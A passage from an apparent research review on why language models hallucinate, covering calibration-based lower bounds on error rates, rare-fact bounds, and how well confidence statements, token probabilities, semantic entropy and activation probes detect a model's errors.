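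A simple example is a model whose training text always gives a date when someone's birthday comes up. It has memorised the right date for 70% of the questions. It has no information about the other 30%, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date for those questions, including the right one. The classifier's only mistakes are these rejected right dates, which make up 15% of the test. With δ at 0, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 29.5%, and the model's actual rate is 29.9%.

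### Why training makes δ small

δ is the difference between two totals for the texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off: the total probability that the model produces them, and their total frequency in the training text. For the guesser, both totals are 70%, so δ is 0.

Suppose a model put 75% of its probability above the cut-off, while only 70% of the training text belonged there. Scaling down all the probabilities above the cut-off by the same factor, and scaling up the rest to compensate, would lower the model's cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope as this factor starts to change from 1. A δ well above zero would therefore mean that training had missed an easy way to lower the loss.

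A model can have a small δ without having learned anything, since one that gives every text the same probability has a δ of 0. The condition also applies only at a single cut-off, whereas the usual measures of calibration cover the whole range of probabilities. The theorem is stronger because it requires so little from training. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions as evidence that base models meet conditions of this type. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Those results concern ordinary calibration over a few answer options, so they support a small δ only indirectly.

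### Facts that appear only once

The theorem converts a misjudgement rate into a hallucination rate, but it doesn't predict how often a model will misjudge validity. For facts that follow no pattern, the training text provides an estimate of how often this will happen. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a version of this result for models without questions or abstentions, and the later papers add both.

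In the "arbitrary facts" setting, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help to predict another's. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the trained model can't depend on it. In the proof in their supplement, Kalai and colleagues therefore treat that birthday as if it were picked after training. The classifier's expected error rate on that person is then one half, no matter which of the 365 dates it classifies as valid.

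We can estimate how many questions will be about facts the model has never seen by counting the training examples whose fact appears exactly once, a method Alan Turing found. If we remove one training example at random, the remaining examples will lack its fact only if that fact appeared just once. The share of such examples therefore approximates the chance that a new question is about an unseen fact.

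Let N be the number of training examples and sr (for "singleton rate") the number of facts that appear exactly once, ignoring abstentions, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If sr is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is 0.01, a model that answers birthday questions will be wrong at least 17% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is already 0.90, and the guarantee is practically empty. For large N the bound is nearly the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest, as the guesser does. With 100 million examples its error rate would be at most 20.1%.

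The bound is uninformative for widely repeated facts, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. It also can't explain every hallucination. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though few titles should appear only once in the training data, because authors publicise their books and articles in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

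A second cause of misjudged validity is that a model may be unable to represent the distinction between valid and invalid texts. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't use a "she" or "he" earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". With one right and one wrong option, |V|/|E| is 1 and the main theorem gives no useful bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple-choice questions. It implies that any trigram model gets at least half of such sentences wrong.

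Better models can remove errors of this second kind. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave answers such as 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. Reasoning cannot, however, recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

### An experiment with rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier version of the singleton bound. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They controlled the share of facts seen only once by changing how often records repeated. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false records in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

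The hallucination rate was thus about half the singleton rate. This does not contradict the theorem, because its lower bound subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it, and they found that the exact relationship varied a great deal between models, so their experiment supports the direction of the effect much more than its size.

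They then fine-tuned four small transformers on made-up biographies. Again, fewer one-off facts meant fewer hallucinations. They also tried to reduce hallucination by making the models *less* calibrated. When they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each in the last stage of training, hallucination in the smallest model, T5-Small, fell by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, however, repetition in the last stage increased hallucination, while repetition in the first stage reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repeating biographies in both stages had little or no effect in any of the four models. The theorem doesn't explain why the timing would matter, so something else must have contributed to these results.

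Even where it worked, the method is unlikely to help someone who asks about an obscure person. Miao and Kearns counted hallucinations in text that the models wrote freely, and a model can improve on that measure by writing more often about people it has learned well. When they asked T5-Small for specific facts, its accuracy stayed about the same as before the repetition, while the model without repetition kept improving.

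The study is also not fully independent of the theory. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the paper lists two reviewers whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

### Judging validity and spotting one's own errors

The theorem does not show that a model hallucinates because it can't tell which of its statements are false. Three models that answer the same birthday questions illustrate this. The guesser has memorised 70% of the dates and guesses the rest. The abstainer has memorised the same 70% but says "I don't know" to the other 30% of the questions. For every person, the two-date model gives a 50% chance to the right date and 50% to one particular wrong date.

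| | Guesser | Abstainer | Two-date model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items misjudged (err_iiv) | 15% | 15% | 0.14% |
| δ | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Minimum error rate from the theorem | 29.5% | none | none |
| Actual error rate | 29.9% | 0% | 50% |
| Share of its own wrong answers that the cut-off rejects | 100% | (it gives none) | 0% |

The two-date model scores almost perfectly on the validity test but gives a wrong date in half its answers. For each person, its cut-off accepts only one of the 364 wrong dates, and that is the date the model gives whenever it is wrong. The test rarely includes that date because it draws errors at random from all 364. Good validity judgement therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate of hallucination, or even that the cut-off will catch any of the model's own errors.

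The guesser shows the opposite pattern. It does badly on the test because its cut-off rejects correct dates it has never seen. But the cut-off also rejects every wrong date the guesser produces, and the probabilities behind it separate the guesser's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.999. Despite this almost perfect signal, the guesser still hallucinates on 30% of the questions, because it samples its answers and nothing in its training makes it abstain.

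The theorem implies that if a model imitates its training text closely and rarely makes errors, its probabilities must separate valid texts from random errors well. For instance, with an error rate of 2% on birthday questions and a δ of 0.01, the cut-off can misjudge at most 1.8% of the test items.

The classifier is also something an observer builds from the model's probabilities. To use it, the observer has to know roughly how many errors are possible, which is easy for dates but practically impossible for the title of someone's dissertation. A model could score well on the test and still be unable to sensibly answer the question "Is this statement true?"

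### Abstaining, and two meanings of calibration

The abstainer and the guesser have the same information and the same err_iiv, but the abstainer makes no errors. The bound allows this because of δ. On the questions it can't answer, the abstainer gives "I don't know" a probability of 100%, far above the cut-off, but its training text never contains that reply. All of the abstainer's probability is therefore above the cut-off, compared with only 70% of the training text's, so δ is 0.30, which cancels the 2·err_iiv.

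Adding abstentions to the training text reduces errors only in proportion to how often they appear. If the text contained "I don't know" in 20% of the cases where the guesser has no information, a model that imitated it would guess in the other 80% and still be wrong on about 24% of all questions. To avoid errors altogether, a model has to abstain more often than it would by imitating its training text.

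This is why Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. They point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by having it answer only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality holds for every model, including post-trained assistants such as DeepSeek-V3, which invented three birthdays for Kalai, but it does not guarantee a minimum error rate when δ is large.

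In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". This refers only to δ, which does not measure whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. The abstainer could state 100% confidence in every date it gives and, if pressed to guess on the other questions, 0.3% confidence in each guess. Both figures would match how often it is right, so its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated even though its δ is 0.30. The guesser's δ is 0 even if it claims to be certain of everything.

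The two meanings of calibration are easy to confuse. Miao and Kearns introduce calibration in the ordinary sense, using the example of a weather forecaster. But they calculate something else, by comparing how often the model produces certain statements with how often the source of the training data does. If a million true statements are equally common in the source, a calibrated model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. That number is the chance that the model will make the statement and doesn't measure whether the statement is true.

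### Is calibration the right condition?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination just by being badly calibrated. They work in the 2023 framework, which has no questions and counts anything the source of the training text can produce as a fact. They find that hallucination in this framework depends on innovation, a simpler property than calibration. Innovation is the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A calibrated model has to innovate if the training data leave out much of what the source contains. A model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

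This follows from assuming that facts are rare among all possible statements and that nothing distinguishes an unseen fact from an unseen falsehood. A model that makes new statements is then choosing from mostly false ones, with no way to tell which are true. Under the basic assumptions, the 2023 bound weakens as the training data grow and eventually rules nothing out, so enough data might still eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava exclude that possibility with a bound that doesn't depend on the amount of data.

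Their result changes the diagnosis but is consistent with the theorem. Miscalibration helps the model that abstains because that model makes fewer new claims, and other kinds of miscalibration would not help. But the second assumption limits where the result applies. A model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that was not in its training data, so when facts follow a learnable pattern, a new claim need not be a hallucination.

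Other researchers object that the theorem concedes too much, because they believe hallucination is inevitable for all models. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues argue this by diagonalisation in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). They list all possible models, pair each with a different question, and define the correct answer to that question to differ from the model's answer. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. They add that a second model can't fix this by correcting the first, because the second model is also on the list.

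The proof counts any reply that differs from the constructed truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know." It therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model could still avoid ever stating a falsehood. The same applies to their argument from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for all cases, but the proof requires the model to answer yes or no every time. Kalai and colleagues' example of a database with a calculator is enough to answer both arguments, though it would not satisfy someone who wanted a system that is both complete and free of errors.

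Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis counts a long reply as an error if it contains a single falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten. The theorem also assumes that questions appear with the same frequencies in the training text as in later use, an assumption they describe as unrealistic. They expect real error rates to be higher where it fails, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

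### Can a detector learn to recognise hallucination?

A model's own probabilities may not reveal its errors, but a separate detector might learn to find them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies whether this is possible in principle. The detector is given a collection of possible "worlds", but not which one is real. It then receives an endless list of statements that are true in the real world, which eventually includes all of them. It can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement. After each new example, it guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point onwards, however long that takes.

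A small example shows why a detector may need more than true statements to tell whether a model hallucinates. Suppose the model produces every whole number, and either all whole numbers are "true" or only those from 1 up to some limit. The detector sees a list of true numbers that begins with 1, repeated over and over. At some point it must conclude that the model hallucinates, because 1 might be the only true number. Then the list repeats 2 until the detector reaches the same conclusion, then 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every number is true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

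Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when one could work out from the same list which world is the real one. One direction is straightforward: anyone who has identified the world can check the model's output against it. For the other, they run the detector on each possible world as if that world were a model's output. The examples rule out worlds that are missing a true statement, and the detector rules out worlds that contain too much. Since the 1980s, theorists have known that few collections of worlds allow this kind of identification. (The paper's own illustration, the multiples of each whole number, is in fact one of the easy cases, because the smallest number on the list gives the answer away.)

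Labelled errors reverse the result. If the list eventually includes every statement, correctly labelled as true or false, the detector only has to check whether the model produces any of the false ones. If the model hallucinates at all, the detector will eventually find an example.

Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is fairly weak, since the winning strategy is to wait until someone has labelled one of the model's errors, without ever judging unlabelled statements. Settling a single birthday by elimination could take 364 labels. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a practical detector would need and what happens if some labels are wrong.

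Both results also concern the worst case, and whether a model *ever* produces a falsehood. An error detector judges single answers, sometimes without any labels. The guesser's cut-off rejects all of its wrong dates because a low probability happens to be a sign of missing information. The two-date model lacks that sign because it gives both dates the same probability. Grading a sample of its answers would show that half are wrong, but a detector could tell the two dates apart only if something else inside the model differed between them.

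## How a model's estimate of its own error is obtained, and how good it is

Researchers can estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong by asking the model to state its confidence as a number, using the probabilities of the words it wrote, asking it whether its answer is true, comparing several answers to the same question, or training a probe on its activations. Given one right and one wrong answer from a recent large model, the better methods assign higher confidence to the right one roughly 80% to 85% of the time on favourable tasks, and 60% to 75% of the time on others. All the methods tested on repeated errors are worse at detecting them than at detecting errors that vary from one try to the next.

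### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. The model generates this number in the same way as any other text. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the average gap between a confidence level and the share of correct answers at that level. In practice, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps. An ECE of 0.10 means the confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

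| Model | Stated: AUROC | Stated: ECE | Agreement: AUROC | Agreement: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.117 | 0.810 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.076 | 0.734 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.087 | 0.786 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.025 | 0.749 | 0.090 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. In two further comparisons in the same paper, however, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence in those comparisons was about right on average (ECE 0.06 and 0.08) but was a poor guide to which answers were wrong (AUROC 0.70 and 0.67).

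The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 76% of the time and always gives 76% confidence scores 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had this accuracy but scored 0.10, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and scored 0.37, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 55% confidence. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models.

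For someone who acts only on very confident answers, calibration matters most at the top of the confidence scale. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 on proof tasks for the three best-calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, small enough for a cut-off at that level to be useful. The paper warns against relying on such a cut-off with the other models.

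Small or older models are much worse at predicting whether they will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters how likely they were to answer each question correctly. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the AUROC of their estimates was between 0.50 and 0.64.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number may also be the wrong method. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compares five ways to obtain confidence from models that interpret a language model's activations. Asking for a number gave the lowest AUROC and the highest ECE on all four models, while a forced choice gave the best AUROC. But interpreting activations is an unusual task, and the ranking may be different for ordinary questions.

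### The probabilities of the words

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Anyone with access to these probabilities can turn them into a confidence score with almost no extra computation, for instance by averaging their logarithms or taking the lowest probability.

But a model can give a word a low probability either because other words would fit equally well or because the word is probably wrong. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and assigns "lakes" a probability of 5%. The other 95% may belong to words such as "landscapes" and "cities", which would be just as true. But a probability of 5% for "Finland" in "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" is a warning that the sentence may be false, because only one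 country is right.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested a way to tell whether a model is uncertain because it lacks a fact or because many next words would fit. They complete the sentence with one of the model's candidate words, then place the completed sentence before the unfinished one, as if it came from an earlier document. If only one word can be right and the model lacks the fact, it tends to repeat the suggested word. If many words would fit, it is less likely to do so. With LLaMA models, this test predicted whether a larger model would be certain of the next word with an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for the smaller model's own uncertainty. The test failed with Pythia models, which tended to repeat the suggested word in both cases.

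Another problem is that most words in a reply don't affect whether it is right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" matters. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) used a language model to pick out these exact answer tokens. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, averaging the scores of all tokens gave an AUROC of 0.60, while taking the lowest score among the exact answer tokens gave 0.75.

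### Asking whether the answer is true

P(True), which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, also uses a probability. The model reads a question and a proposed answer, and is asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability it gives to "True", so it matters less that the original answer could be phrased in many ways.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, P(IK) is similar to a probe. It usually comes from a small classifier on top of the model, which predicts from the question alone what share of the model's sampled answers will be right.

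In later tests on open models, P(True) was mediocre at detecting errors. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured an average AUROC of 0.698, even though their prompt included other sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples. Orgad and colleagues tested P(True) on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and measured 0.66 and 0.73 on TriviaQA, but only 0.45 and 0.59 on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may work better on today's largest models than these results suggest.

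### Comparing repeated answers

If a model has no firm answer to a question, its answers will tend to vary. Farquhar and colleagues measure this variation with semantic entropy. They sample several answers, usually ten, and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If P(c|x) is the total probability of the answers to question x that have meaning c, the semantic entropy is

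SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) log P(c|x),

where the sum runs over the groups. Since they have only the sampled answers, they rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. In a simpler version, P(c|x) is the share of samples in each group, so the method also works on models that do not reveal their probabilities.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Six answers mean KRAS G12C, which is right, and four mean KRAS G12D. The semantic entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. If all ten were worded differently, entropy computed over wordings would be 2.30 in all three cases. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai have a semantic entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

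Each question gets a single score, so the right and wrong answers about sotorasib both get 0.67. The score can indicate that the model is likely to be wrong on a question, but not which answers are wrong. The size of each group could provide a separate confidence for each answer, as in the method of Nakkiran and colleagues.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on five datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Semantic entropy needed no graded examples, and its average AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

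Grouping answers by meaning can fail. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Long replies need extra steps. For GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. The method outperformed P(True) overall, but P(True) was slightly better once the system rejected more than about 20% of the claims.

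### Probes before and after the answer

A probe learns to predict, from a model's activations at one layer and one token, whether the model's answer is correct. Training it requires access to those activations and a set of graded answers.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token it reads. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the exact answer. The probe at the exact answer also reached 0.92 on both Winobias and a set of maths problems. Its advantage over simpler methods was sometimes smaller. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, it reached 0.83, compared with 0.79 for a method that uses the lowest score among the answer tokens and needs no training.

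Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They scored each new question by the position of its activations along this direction. On unseen trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.83 for the six models, and 160 graded questions were enough to find a robust direction.

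In a test on famous people's birth years, Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, but one of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth ten years too late. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" consistently scored low, which suggests that the direction captures something like confidence.

### What post-training and reasoning change

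Post-training can harm the calibration of a model's probabilities, as it did in GPT-4 and in the assistants that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, but it seems to do less damage to the information in the activations. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on the base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict how each model would respond over 30 samples. For questions that the model mostly got right, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 after post-training in Mistral and from 0.86 to 0.81 in Llama. For questions to which the model gave many different answers, it fell from 0.90 to 0.84 in Mistral and stayed at 0.89 in Llama. These losses are small, and some of the difference may arise because the two versions fail on different questions.

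Further training can also make a model's stated confidence better calibrated. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state calibrated confidence made it less confident in its wrong answers without reducing its accuracy. According to the paper, the model's activations already contain a weak confidence signal, and training improves how the model puts this signal into words. Something similar may explain why some commercial models are well calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* considers it almost certain that the three best-calibrated models it tested had an additional training signal or mechanism of this kind, but this is an inference from their behaviour.

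Reasoning before answering also usually improves a model's estimate of its own error. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares the stated confidence of reasoning models with that of counterparts that don't reason at length. The reasoning models did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 settings. They were better calibrated even on factual questions where their accuracy was about the same, so the improvement did not come just from getting more answers right. The paper attributes it to behaviors such as exploring alternatives and checking answers, which let a model adjust its confidence as it reasons.

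Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were not reliably calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning. This does not necessarily contradict the result for reasoning models, because Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often sampled answers agreed, whereas the reasoning models stated their confidence as a number. A model can reach the same wrong answer by many chains of reasoning and still lower its stated confidence because a step was doubtful.

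### Errors that a model repeats

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when he plays football. Comparing the three answers would suggest that the model was right, because they agree.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as that answer. They tested detectors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and a set of science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs across all models and datasets.

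| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors. An error counts as self-consistent only if all the samples agree, so its entropy is 0, and no right answer can have a lower entropy. The AUROC therefore cannot exceed 0.5 if the same samples determine both the category and the score. The other detectors don't measure agreement, so their results are more informative. They show that self-consistent errors are also harder to recognise from probabilities and activations, although a probe can still find many of them.

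Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On the science questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. This might be why agreement between samples did worse than stated confidence on the newer models in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, though that is a conjecture.

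Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They regard consistent errors as a different problem with different causes, and never claimed to catch them. They also argue that confabulations must be a major category of error, since semantic entropy outperformed detectors that can find other kinds too. That inference was reasonable for the models they tested, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters, but the trend with model size makes it less safe for later models.

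Darshan and colleagues sampled three answers per question and separated errors where at least two answers matched from those where all three differed. Disagreement between the samples detected the repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 and the varied ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. They point out that this comparison is circular, because agreement defines the two groups and also serves as the detector.

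They therefore kept the groups fixed and tried other signals. Differences in the wording and meaning of the full replies were still less useful for detecting repeated errors than varied ones in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs lower by 0.08 to 0.29. Like the grouping, these signals compare samples, so the two are not fully independent. A stricter test used two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which write by gradually filling in a masked text. A detector based only on how a single answer took shape had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. It did better on varied errors in all six tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only four.

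### Wrong associations and misleading documents

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. This would explain why an error can resemble a right answer even in the activations. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu".

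In one study, researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model 12,293 unfinished factual sentences to complete. For each wrong completion, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they attributed the error to a wrong association with the subject. By this test, 1,406 of LLaMA's 8,787 errors came from wrong associations.

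The best probes detected wrong associations with an AUROC of 0.69 on LLaMA and 0.63 on Mistral, compared with 0.93 and 0.92 for other errors. Token probability was no better than chance at detecting wrong associations, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.46, but it reached 0.86 and 0.89 on other errors.

Some of this difference comes from the test itself, which selects errors that resemble right answers in how much they depend on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that these errors and right answers also resemble each other in ways that were not used to sort them, such as the strength of the activations for the subject's name.

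Other results suggest that activations contain more than a sign of recall. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let a probe choose among them. All 30 answers concern the same subject, so familiarity with the subject cannot distinguish them. The probe's choices were still more accurate than the model's usual answers. The gains were large on some questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also reports that probes picked the right option more often than the models did.

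Probe placement may also matter. Cheang and colleagues' best probe used the final token in the last layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal in the tokens of the exact answer, usually in middle to later layers. A better-placed probe might find more of these errors. Cheang and colleagues also did not test stated confidence or models that reason before answering.

A misleading document can make a model confidently wrong too. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) gave three open models questions with passages that another model had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. On many questions, nearly all of the 15 sampled answers were wrong. Token uncertainty stayed low even on questions that the models had mostly answered correctly without a passage. Users who supply a document often want the model to follow it, so this is only partly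 a failure to detect errors, but low uncertainty is no evidence that the document is right. Probes detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did.

### New kinds of question

A probe can also fail because it was trained on the wrong kind of question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on other subjects. The table shows the AUROCs for two of the six models and the stated confidence of the larger one.

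| Test questions | Probe, Llama 3.3 70B | Probe, Qwen 2.5 7B | Stated confidence, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| School maths problems | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The probes trained on trivia transferred well to some new factual questions and to simple sums, but were close to chance on maths problems that take several steps. A probe trained on those problems did reasonably well on them, so the activations contain a signal for maths that the trivia probes did not pick up.

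Orgad and colleagues found the same kind of limit across ten datasets. On new tasks, their probes usually had an AUROC above 0.5, but they rarely beat a baseline that requires no training, the lowest score among the answer tokens. The scoring was also generous, because the researchers counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 in case the signal had reversed. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles.

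More varied training data may improve transfer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the direction learned from TriviaQA, which covers many topics, transferred better than those learned from narrower datasets. Farquhar and colleagues prefer semantic entropy, which avoids the problem because it needs no training data.

### How grading can inflate a score

An AUROC also depends on how answers are judged right or wrong. Many studies have used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that such overlap measures make detectors look better than they are. When answers were graded by a language model, whose grading was checked against human judgements, all the detectors' scores dropped sharply. Answer length alone could match complex detectors.

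These two findings may be connected. A long, correct answer can share only a small proportion of its words with a short reference, so ROUGE may count it as wrong. A detector that gives long answers low confidence would then get credit for finding an error that doesn't exist.

Some high scores were obtained without grading answers by word overlap. Tan and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, and their probes still reached 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied between samples. Farquhar and colleagues checked their automatic grades against human ones. But Darshan and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted name, which could mark a correct answer wrong if it was worded unexpectedly. Language models used as graders also have biases, as *The Illusion of Progress* acknowledges.

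### Which errors can be found

A detector's AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Darshan and colleagues' results on TriviaQA show how much the mixture affects the AUROC of a detector based on disagreement.

| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that repeat | 77% | 30% |
| AUROC on repeated errors | 0.51 | 0.51 |
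| AUROC on varied errors | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| AUROC on all errors | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The detector is no better at detecting either kind of error in Dream than in LLaDA. Its overall score is much higher for Dream only because Dream repeats fewer of its errors.

Errors are easiest to find when the model has learned little about the subject and its answers vary. Three samples were enough to show that DeepSeek-V3 had no firm answer for Kalai's birthday. Errors about famous subjects are more often hard to find, because more of them come from wrong associations. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects by how many people visit their Wikipedia pages. In LLaMA-3-8B, wrong associations caused about 1% of the errors about the least visited subjects but 29% of those about the most visited.

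If a model gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace every time, comparing its answers will not reveal the mistake, and its token probabilities probably won't either. A probe trained on graded answers to similar questions is more likely to detect the mistake, but it may also miss it. A different model might not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

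## Whether a model knows more about its errors than an observer does

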